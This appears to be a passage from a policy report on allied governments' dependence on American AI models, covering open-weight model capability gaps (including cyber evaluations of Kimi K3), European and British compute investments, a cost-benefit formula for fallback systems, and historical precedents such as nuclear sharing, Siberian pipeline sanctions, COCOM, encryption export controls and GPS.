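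### How Kimi K3 compared with closed models

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, users rated it close to the best American models. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. A week later, the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in cyber work.

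They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test was the 32-step simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

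| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two strongest |

Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks in June. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network on average.

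The comparison has several weaknesses besides the disabled safeguards on the American models. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests the institutes could run, so the model's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' scores. The test network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders, models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

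ExploitBench's results are also an imperfect guide for allied defenders. The benchmark gives the model information about a flaw and tests whether it can build an attack, but defenders mostly want a model that finds unknown flaws and helps repair them. These skills overlap, though a model could be noticeably better at one than the other.

### How large the gap is now

Researchers often express the gap as time, by finding how much earlier a closed model reached an open-weight model's score. The British institute used this method in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. There are newer estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

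| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

An ally using the best open-weight model is therefore about three months behind the public frontier for general work and probably about six months behind in cyber work. Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it has not clearly narrowed over the past year. The British institute measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a smaller one in July 2026. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that the narrowing may have stopped, but the two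 groups use different tests.

Raschka compares only publicly available models, so restricted models such as Mythos 5.2 do not count towards the frontier. An ally without access to restricted models could be further behind than the table shows. Being six months behind also puts a defender at a greater disadvantage after a large jump in cyber ability than in a quiet period. The British institute recorded some of its largest jumps in April 2026.

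Attackers can download the same models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A stored model helps an ally keep up with attackers who use open-weight models, but not with those who have access to better ones.

### Pooled computing in the European Union

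Several governments can share a data centre that none of them could fill or afford alone. The EU already does this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which funds supercomputers together with member states. In Galicia, for example, it is working with the Spanish and regional governments on a $97 million centre for health research, according to CNAS.

The EU's InvestAI programme is much larger. It aims to mobilise €200 billion, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five would cost $15 billion to $25 billion, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion per site. Together they would have about 500,000 chips, slightly fewer than the 550,000 at a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The gigafactories were still only planned in mid-2026, so Europeans could not yet use them.

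Past spending was far smaller. European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The total would pay for roughly one gigafactory. These figures exclude other kinds of government support for AI, but InvestAI would still be a very large increase.

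A European-owned data centre in Europe would protect its users if Washington ordered an American cloud company to stop serving them. The EU would still have to import the chips, which is why the European Commission wanted assurances about chip sales before joining Pax Silica. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States, which makes training models more expensive.

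Shared machines are most efficient when their users need them at different times, but an American withdrawal would affect every member state on the same day, and each would want its hospitals and security agencies served first. Governments that rely on a shared site as their fallback need to agree in advance how much of it each can use in an emergency.

### National models

Most governments that want a national model adapt an existing open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning, which means training the model further on local documents and languages, costs less than $10 million per model. CNAS found that 14 of the 25 national projects that disclose their base model use Llama, from the American company Meta. A government that adapts Llama keeps its version even if Meta stops releasing models, but it would then need another base for the next version.

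Some governments want to avoid building on a foreign model at all. CNAS counted 21 projects to train models from scratch by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of them are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds involve models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

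South Korea has one of the larger government programmes to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. As part of it, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters. The main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. Korean engineers have recent experience of training a large model, which would be useful if foreign developers stopped publishing weights, but they would still need chips from Nvidia or another supplier.

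A model well behind the frontier can still be the best tool for a narrow task. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS says the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton did not need a model that could write complex software, and it kept control of its documents.

### What Britain has bought

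Britain has spent more than most allies on public AI, and its programme covers nearly every option short of training at the frontier. The main commitments are:

- £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030;
- a £500 million fund for British AI companies, which began investing in April 2026;
- a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, including £750 million for a national supercomputer planned for 2030.

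Some of this money may be counted under more than one heading, so the three amounts may not add up to £3.6 billion. Keir Starmer announced the hardware money on 8 June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). That was four days before Lutnick's letter, so Britain was worried about dependence before it lost access to a model.

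Public computing power rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in the year after January 2025, mostly thanks to the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI uses only about 5 megawatts of electricity, and a single cluster for training frontier models uses 25 to 35 times as much.

The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers companies up to 1 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip used for one hour). South Korea's main training run took between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU hours, going by the figures for A.X K1. A British start-up with the maximum allowance could do only about a third to a half of that run on similar chips. The allowance is generous for adapting an existing model or training a small one, which are more realistic aims for a start-up.

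The state has also begun to back British chip designers. In November it invested in Fractile, which is developing AI chips in Bristol and London (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). A successful British design would reduce dependence on Nvidia, though Fractile would probably still need a foreign factory to make its most advanced chips.

A British consortium is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain is buying the ability to run, test and adapt models, and that its official documents do not promise a frontier model. Britain can secure continued access to American models only through an agreement with Washington.

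### Training at the frontier

An ally could end its dependence on American models by training one just as good. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Some of their figures come from a consultancy rather than developers' accounts, so they are best read as rough estimates.

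Keeping up with the frontier is a bigger financial obstacle for an ally than building its first model. Epoch AI's researchers found that the cost of the final training run for frontier models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, an ally that spent $500 million to match the frontier this year would need about $1.2 billion next year and $2.9 billion the year after. It would also need data centres, whose power supply takes years to plan, and researchers whom American companies pay very well.

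Better training methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls to about one twenty-third in three years. An ally can therefore reproduce a frontier model a few years after its release, but by then an attacker may be using a much newer one.

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to an independent frontier model. The EU comes closest to having the money, since its €200 billion target is far more than a single developer would need to start. But its members would have to concentrate much of that money on one developer and accept that most of them would not host it. Even a successful European developer would depend on chips from Nvidia and TSMC, and the US government could threaten that supply.

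### The record of national programmes

By June 2026 CNAS was tracking 184 projects in 67 countries and the EU. Woodward and Rogoyski say about 70 percent of tracked projects have a foreign partner, which matches the April edition of CNAS's index. The August update puts the share at about 63 percent. An American company takes part in four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects in the update.

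About half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner, so countries may be relying less on foreign partners. But a government may not name its suppliers, and a project with no formal partner may still buy American chips. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

The number of projects is also a poor measure of capacity. France's Adastra2, a €25 million addition to a supercomputer with 112 American AI chips, counts as one project, as does a multibillion-dollar cloud deployment in Abu Dhabi. Outside the ten largest spenders, governments have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars, and some of that has only been announced.

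Governments have chosen to accept different kinds of dependence. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres through its state company HUMAIN, under American rules for the technology. India concentrates on models for its own languages and public services, using foreign chips and some Emirati money. Japan pays for selected domestic models and computing power as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. Japan's approach is probably the most useful example for other allies, since it does not require them to match frontier models or give up American ones.

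### When a fallback is worth its cost

A government can estimate whether a fallback is worth buying by comparing its yearly cost with the losses it would prevent. On average, it pays for itself if:

p × d × L × r > C

- p is the chance of a withdrawal in a given year.
- d is the length of the withdrawal, as a fraction of a year.
- L is what a full year without access would cost the country.
- r is the share of that loss that the fallback prevents.
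- C is the yearly cost of the fallback.

The inputs below are invented, apart from the 18 days, which is how long the June licence requirement lasted.

| Chance per year (p) | Length (d) | Yearly loss (L) | Share prevented (r) | Benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 days | $10 billion | 0.6 | About $148 million |
| 0.2 | 18 days | $10 billion | 0.6 | About $59 million |
| 0.2 | 180 days | $10 billion | 0.6 | About $592 million |

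In the first case, 18 days without access cost the country $493 million. The fallback prevents 60 percent of that, or $296 million. Each year there is a 50 percent chance of a withdrawal, so the average yearly benefit is half of that, or $148 million.

If the hardware costs $200 million and lasts four years, and power and staff cost another $30 million a year, the fallback costs $80 million a year. That is worth paying in the first and third cases but not in the second. If the yearly chance of a withdrawal is 0.2, the fallback is worth its cost when a withdrawal would last more than about 24 days. A government that expects only brief interruptions may therefore do better with several suppliers, and should buy hardware mainly as insurance against a long interruption.

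The result depends heavily on the loss, L, which nobody has measured. It was probably small in June. If L is $1 billion, the benefit in the first case falls to about $15 million, and the fallback isn't worth buying on these grounds alone.

The formula also counts every day of a withdrawal as equally harmful. But the first day might be the worst, while staff switch systems, or the daily loss might grow as repairs pile up. A day with a major cyber attack could do more harm than all the other days combined. Because the formula uses averages, it leaves out a government's reasonable wish to pay extra to avoid a rare disaster.

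Some benefits are missing too. Hospitals and ministries can use the hardware every day for confidential work, which offsets part of its cost. A good fallback also gives Washington less to gain from a withdrawal, so p might fall. But r will fall if nobody replaces the stored model as it ages.

The formula is least suited to a case where Washington withholds a new model from foreigners at launch, which is now more likely than another sudden withdrawal. Allied users would lose only the new model's advantage over the best one they already have. Their daily loss would be smaller than in a withdrawal, but it could last much longer.

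### Whether open-weight models are enough

One objection to spending heavily on sovereignty is that open-weight models already make dependence on American services harmless. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that these models appeal partly because "no country can suddenly announce a ban" on using them. They are also cheap. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, according to Gordon (2026).

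For ordinary office work this objection is mostly right, because users will hardly notice a three-month delay. They still need hardware or a cloud company they can rely on, so the fallback costs money even though the weights are free.

The argument is much weaker for cyber defence, where the gap is larger and the opponent may be using a newer model. Woodward and Rogoyski also answer the related claim that controls on software always fail eventually. They accept that this may be true, but point out that a country cut off for months during rapid progress would suffer in the meantime.

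Future releases also depend on Beijing. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one speaker expects that if Chinese developers suddenly reached the level of Mythos, the government would first use the model to repair its own systems. Selected companies would get it next, and the public would get the weights only at the end of a slow rollout. President Xi Jinping expressed support for open source at a conference in Shanghai in July, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questioned whether that commitment would hold. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could restrict releases with a few additions to rules it published in 2023.

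Chinese companies might also stop releasing their model weights, for commercial reasons. The Takshashila Institution points out that a developer gives up a way of recovering its training costs when it lets everyone download the model. It can still sell access to the model on its own servers, as DeepSeek does, but other companies can offer the same model more cheaply. A developer with a clear lead would have more reason to keep its weights private.

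The US government could also interfere. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to oppose broad restrictions. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a similar statement two days later. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it at first, and Woodward and Rogoyski say that both were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

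If the United States banned Chinese models, allies would still have the copies they had already downloaded. But the ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting the models, and Washington could ask allies to adopt the same ban as a condition of chip sales. The founders' letter proposed a useful distinction between a service that a Chinese company operates and published weights that someone runs on their own machines. If Washington adopted this distinction, allies could keep Chinese models as a fallback without sending data to China.

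American open-weight models now offer another way to spread the risk. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranks it as the best of them. It trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months, but an ally that stores both does not depend on one government for its next update. Storing and testing a second model is one of the cheaper improvements an ally can make, because it costs little compared with the hardware.

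The Peterson Institute for International Economics argued in July that ad hoc American controls could help China. Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw on its analysis, say that unexplained restrictions create uncertainty and push users towards rival suppliers. The institute also warns that Chinese models are not a safe alternative, because Beijing could restrict them if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that countries that fear losing American AI will turn elsewhere, most likely to China.

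The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how many customers have switched because of the June order. CNAS found Chinese base models in national projects in six countries: Egypt, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. None belongs to NATO, the G7 or the Five Eyes. The data end in June, too early to show much effect from the order. Any later increase in the use of Chinese models will be hard to attribute to the order, because they were already much cheaper and improving quickly when it was issued.

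## Earlier disputes between allies over controlled technology

Allies have built substitutes for American technology before, and it took years. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, six years after Congress ended wartime nuclear sharing. The European Union opened its own satellite navigation service in 2016, about 17 years after the European Commission proposed it. In other disputes, allies defied the United States, shared control with it through a joint committee, or found that their citizens could copy the technology.

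### Nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1958

In 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says the British then showed little interest in President Roosevelt's offer of a joint project because they thought they were ahead. Within about a year the American programme was far larger, and Washington was reluctant to let British scientists join it. At Quebec in August 1943 the two countries agreed to pool their work and not to use the weapon without each other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed to continue the collaboration after the war until both sides chose to end it, but Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and the promise was not kept.

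In August 1946 Congress ended the sharing by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which made no exception for Britain. The law, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, covered "restricted data", meaning information on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) rules out exchanges with other nations, even on industrial uses, until Congress declares that enforceable international safeguards exist. Passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty, but only if a jury recommended it and the person had meant to injure the United States.

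In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly".

Britain also had bargaining power because it was receiving half the uranium ore shipped from the Congo while the American programme was critically short. The following winter, Britain traded its best bargaining assets for technical information that Washington could stop providing. It let the Americans have more of the ore and gave up its right of consent over the bomb. The exchange soon became controversial in Washington and collapsed in 1950 after Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

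The US and British armed forces continued to work together where the law allowed. Ball (2009) argues in *Military nuclear relations between the United States and Great Britain* that historians cannot understand the high politics without understanding these military ties. In the summer of 1956, as British nuclear bombers entered service, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force.

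By the end of 1957 Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan used the moment to propose pooling their efforts, and President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law. Congress amended it on 2 July 1958. Under the provisions in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, an ally could receive information on weapon design only if:

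- it had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons;
- it needed the information to improve its ability to design or make them;
- it was contributing substantially to mutual defence under an international arrangement;
- the President found that sharing would promote American security without unreasonable risk.

Eisenhower recorded in a memorandum that Britain met the tests of progress and contribution. *High Court Grants Dayton Passport* (1958), a July newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Senate debate had made clear that no other ally would qualify. Within a year, Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had more restricted agreements, according to a history in the archive of the human-rights group ICAAD.

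The British agreement, published as *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1958), took effect on 4 August 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. Neither government could lower its security standards for the shared material or pass secrets to a third country without permission. Either could withdraw from the exchange of information with a year's notice, but only after ten years or at the end of any later five-year term. Each government still decided whether a particular transfer was safe, so the notice period protected the arrangement as a whole but did not guarantee that any particular item would be shared.

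Britain didn't get everything at once. Macmillan told Parliament that American law still prohibited the transfer of complete weapons (*United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*, 1958, in Hansard, the official record of debates). An amendment in May 1959 let Britain buy parts of weapons other than the warheads (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*). The agreement has lasted, and in 2024 Biden asked Congress to approve a change that removed its last expiry dates (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*).

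The 1958 criteria favoured the ally that needed help least. An ally with its own frontier model might get similar treatment from Washington, but none is close to having one. Britain's nearest equivalent to "substantial progress" is AISI's skill at testing, which gives American developers and officials something useful in return. The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing, because a British bomb from 1952 still worked in 1958, whereas a six-year-old AI model would be nearly useless against a current one.

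### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1981 to 1982

Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a 5,700-kilometre pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to their countries. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling the Soviet Union equipment for refining and moving oil and gas. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that the European companies were to supply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

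On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment made by American companies' foreign subsidiaries and by foreign companies under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982). In February the State Department had advised against covering subsidiaries and licensees, partly because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures (CIA, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*, 1982).

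European governments told their companies to supply the technology despite the American embargo. On 22 July, France ordered a company to do so, according to a news report reproduced in Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, called the embargo an "unacceptable extension" of American jurisdiction (Hansard (1982)). He used a 1980 law to forbid four companies in Britain to comply with it (listed in Hansard (1987)). One was John Brown Engineering in Scotland, whose turbine contracts were worth more than £100 million, according to an MP (Hansard (1982)).

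The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the EU, set out the legal case on 12 August. It argued that a state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do abroad, but the United States was regulating European companies in Europe. The origin of the parts or designs could not justify this, it said, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It added that American courts might be unable to review the measures, so American officials should weigh allied interests before making them. Allies could have made the same complaint about Lutnick's letter in 2026.

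American business also objected. In July, Richard Lesher, head of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the White House to criticise controls that were unilateral, retroactive and applied abroad (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By early September, while John Brown's equipment was being loaded onto a Soviet freighter, the administration had limited the penalties it planned for European firms. An official denied that this was a retreat, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

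The best evidence of why Washington gave way is the minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 9 November, *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982). Secretary of State George Shultz expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline and wanted the sanctions lifted before then so that they would not look like a failure. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways round them. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to keep some of them as leverage, citing estimates that the French company Alsthom-Atlantique would need at least two years to replace General Electric's rotors.

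Reagan lifted the measures on 13 November, less than five months after extending them to European firms. In return, the allies agreed to sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen controls on strategic exports, and to monitor lending to Moscow (Reagan Library, 1982). A reporter told the president that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing" (Reagan Library, 1982). Weinberger had privately called most of the text "an agreement to consider an agreement". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, welcomed the relief for John Brown (Hansard, *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*).

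The two sides never settled whether the United States could legally regulate foreign companies. American negotiators had refused a European request to study the question as part of the deal, so Washington kept its claim, much as Lutnick later kept the power to reimpose his licence requirement. Defying American rules has also worked less well since then. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to obey renewed American sanctions on Iran, but many large ones left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

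Europe could resist the American pipeline sanctions in 1982 because the factories, the workers and much of the equipment were in Europe. The British government could order John Brown to ship a turbine, but it could not order Anthropic to answer a query from a server in the United States. The pipeline case would be a better guide if a British company held a licensed copy of an American model's weights and ran it in Britain. The government could then forbid the company to switch the model off, although the US government could still block updates and new chips.

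### COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its European allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949. This informal group met in Paris, grew to 17 members, including Japan, and gave the allies a standing forum for disputes about exports to the Soviet bloc. Its members kept joint lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods that none of them would freely sell to communist countries.

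A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland applied to its own government. For less sensitive goods, France could approve the sale and notify the other members of COCOM, the allies' export control committee. For more sensitive goods, France had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block. Adding an item to the lists also required unanimity, so the United States could not tighten the joint controls alone. But COCOM had no treaty and no penalties, and each government enforced the rules through its own law. The United States also required a US licence to re-export many American parts, so a French exporter could need permission from both governments.

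Members sometimes resisted the United States. From 1952 they limited exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, at American insistence. Britain wanted to trade more with China, and in 1957 it announced that it would apply the same limits to both countries. Most other members did the same, and the committee continued to operate.

The worst breach of COCOM rules came in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape ship propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. The exporters got licences by describing the equipment as a simpler type. COCOM learned of the sale only when an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to the committee in 1985.

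In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment in breach of export controls that the allies had agreed on jointly. American officials said the equipment had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though sceptics noted that the submarines had begun to get quieter before it arrived. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol in 1987, and the following year Congress barred the two exporting firms from the American market for three years. Japan gave two employees suspended sentences, but it also toughened its export law. The joint controls depended on the checks of the least careful member. Allies would face the same problem if they promised to keep a restricted AI model from Chinese customers.

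COCOM ended in March 1994 because its main target no longer existed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has more than 40 members, including Russia. Members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides alone whether to license a sale. A member that approves a sale another has recently refused is expected to report it. Because Russia can block changes to the lists, the United States and several allies have adopted some newer controls outside the arrangement.

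In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording could stop them from telling colleagues in other countries about software flaws. In 2017 the members added exemptions for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. During the four years it took to get the wording changed, defenders had a draft to criticise and participating governments to lobby, neither of which they had in June 2026.

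COCOM is a poor match for the 2026 dispute because its members jointly restricted sales to an adversary, and none of them was the target. It is more useful as an example of allies having a say in what gets controlled, in return for restricting their own exports.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. At the start of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could not freely export it even to most allies. American software companies commonly sold a strong version at home and a weak one with 40-bit keys abroad.

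In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser, which took eight days. That version used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the stronger 128-bit version had 2^88 times as many.

Weakened products reached foreign governments too. The international version of Lotus Notes, an email program, used 64-bit keys but gave the US National Security Agency 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to find. Swedish newspaper readers learned in 1997 that their government and parliament were using it. (Sweden was on good terms with Washington but did not join NATO until 2024.)

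The controls failed because people outside the United States could copy strong encryption or write their own. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Later, PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote a free encryption library from published specifications. It became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet still uses.

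The United States also tried to get its allies to adopt matching limits, and in 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to some limits on mass-market encryption products. By then, American companies were complaining that foreign competitors were taking their customers, and courts were considering whether source code was protected speech. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export strong encryption to most private customers after a single review, and it later removed most of the remaining requirements for the EU and other close partners.

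The controls had some effect because ordinary customers abroad mostly used whatever encryption came with their software, although skilled users could get strong encryption throughout the decade. The weak versions also remained in software after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites and browsers use the old export-grade keys, a flaw that exposed Americans as well as foreigners.

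### GPS and Galileo

The US government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000, it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability, which made positions inaccurate by up to about 100 metres. Allied armed forces could use the precise, encrypted signal by agreement with Washington. Civilians everywhere, including Americans, had to accept the error or correct it with ground stations at known locations.

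President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000. By then, the European Commission had proposed Galileo, a European system under civilian control. Europe wanted to reduce the risk of American interference, but it also wanted industrial contracts and better coverage. The Pentagon opposed the plan, and in December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers with concerns about Galileo's signals. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europeans would become "vassals" without a system of their own. European governments approved funding for development a few months later.

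The dispute then turned to radio frequencies. Europe planned to put its secure signal so close to a new American military signal that the United States could not jam the European one without harming its own. In 2004 the two sides agreed to separate the signals, so Europe got its independent system and the United States could still deny an enemy the use of it in a war zone.

Galileo began its initial services in December 2016, years late, and cost far more than first planned. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have Selective Availability, the feature that allowed it to degrade the civilian service worldwide. Washington can still jam signals locally, but removing the feature is a firmer assurance than promising not to use it.

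Galileo has been most useful as a second supplier. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their phones also used GPS. But a shared European system created a new dependence for Britain, which had helped pay for it. After Britain voted to leave the EU, it lost its guaranteed place in the secure service. The British government considered building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020.

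### How the cases compare with AI models

| Technology | Can a user copy it? | Can the supplier revoke it at once? | Is the owner private? | Time to get a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon designs | Yes, but using them takes plants and rare materials | Only future sharing | No | Nearly six years from British decision to first test |
| Pipeline rotors | A licensee can make them from the designs | Only new parts and support | Yes | At least two years, by a 1982 estimate |
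| Goods on COCOM's lists | Some of them | Only future sales and servicing | Mostly | Varied widely |
| Encryption software | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Mostly, though some was free to all | Months for a skilled programmer |
| GPS | No | Washington could once degrade the civilian signal worldwide, but now relies on local jamming | No | About 17 years from proposal to first service |
| Hosted AI model | No | Yes, within hours | Yes | Days for a weaker model if the ally has prepared, but no ally is close to an equal one |
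| Open-weight AI model | Yes, given enough chips to run it | No, but new releases can stop | Yes, though others hold copies | None needed for the copy |

GPS as it worked before 2000 is the best comparison for a hosted model. Civilians had only a receiver, as users of a hosted model have only an account, and the supplier could degrade the service for everyone at once. In both cases, an independent substitute is slow and expensive to build, and a second supplier is useful mainly because ordinary users can switch to it without effort.

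The comparison with GPS fails in three ways. The US government owns the GPS satellites, so it could keep its promise by changing their design, but a government promise about a hosted model would not bind the company that runs it. Galileo also had a fairly stable target, since an accurate position is as useful now as in 2000, whereas an ally building an AI model has to catch competitors that improve every few months. The third difference could help allies, because an open satellite signal reaches allies and enemies, while an AI developer can identify its customers. Washington could therefore block a Russian user without cutting off a Danish hospital.

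Encryption is the closest precedent for open weights. A government can't recall either once people have copies, and restrictions mostly affect customers who obey the rules. American developers also have a similar commercial argument, that foreign competitors will supply whatever American companies are not allowed to.

But two Australians could write a good encryption library, while training a leading open-weight model costs about $200 million. If the few companies that can afford this stop publishing, hobbyists will not replace them. PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas Kimi K3 needs dozens of advanced chips, which the United States can still control.

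## Trade and tariff disputes over chips, telecoms equipment and minerals

Allied governments argue about tariffs far more often than about access to a technology. Unlike an American tariff, which limits what an ally can sell to the United States, a denial of access limits what the ally can buy.

If Washington imposes a 15 percent tariff on a $100,000 machine that a German company sells to an American factory, the importer owes the US Treasury $15,000. The German company may cut its price or the factory may absorb the cost, but the sale can still go ahead. The EU can respond with a similar tariff on American goods, and diplomats can negotiate the rates. By contrast, when Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, a German hospital could not have paid to keep using it. The US government collected no revenue from the cutoff, and the EU had no frontier model of its own to withhold in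 response.

Tariffs and export controls differ less at the extremes. A 300 percent tariff stops most sales, and a government can attach conditions to an export licence that work much like a price. Most of the disputes below involve both.

### Japanese memory chips, 1986 to 1991

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies took most of the world market for memory chips from American companies. American producers accused them of dumping (selling abroad below cost) and of shutting foreign chips out of Japan. In a September 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop the dumping, and its trade ministry began monitoring export prices, including those on sales to countries other than the United States. A confidential side letter recorded an expectation that foreign companies would have 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

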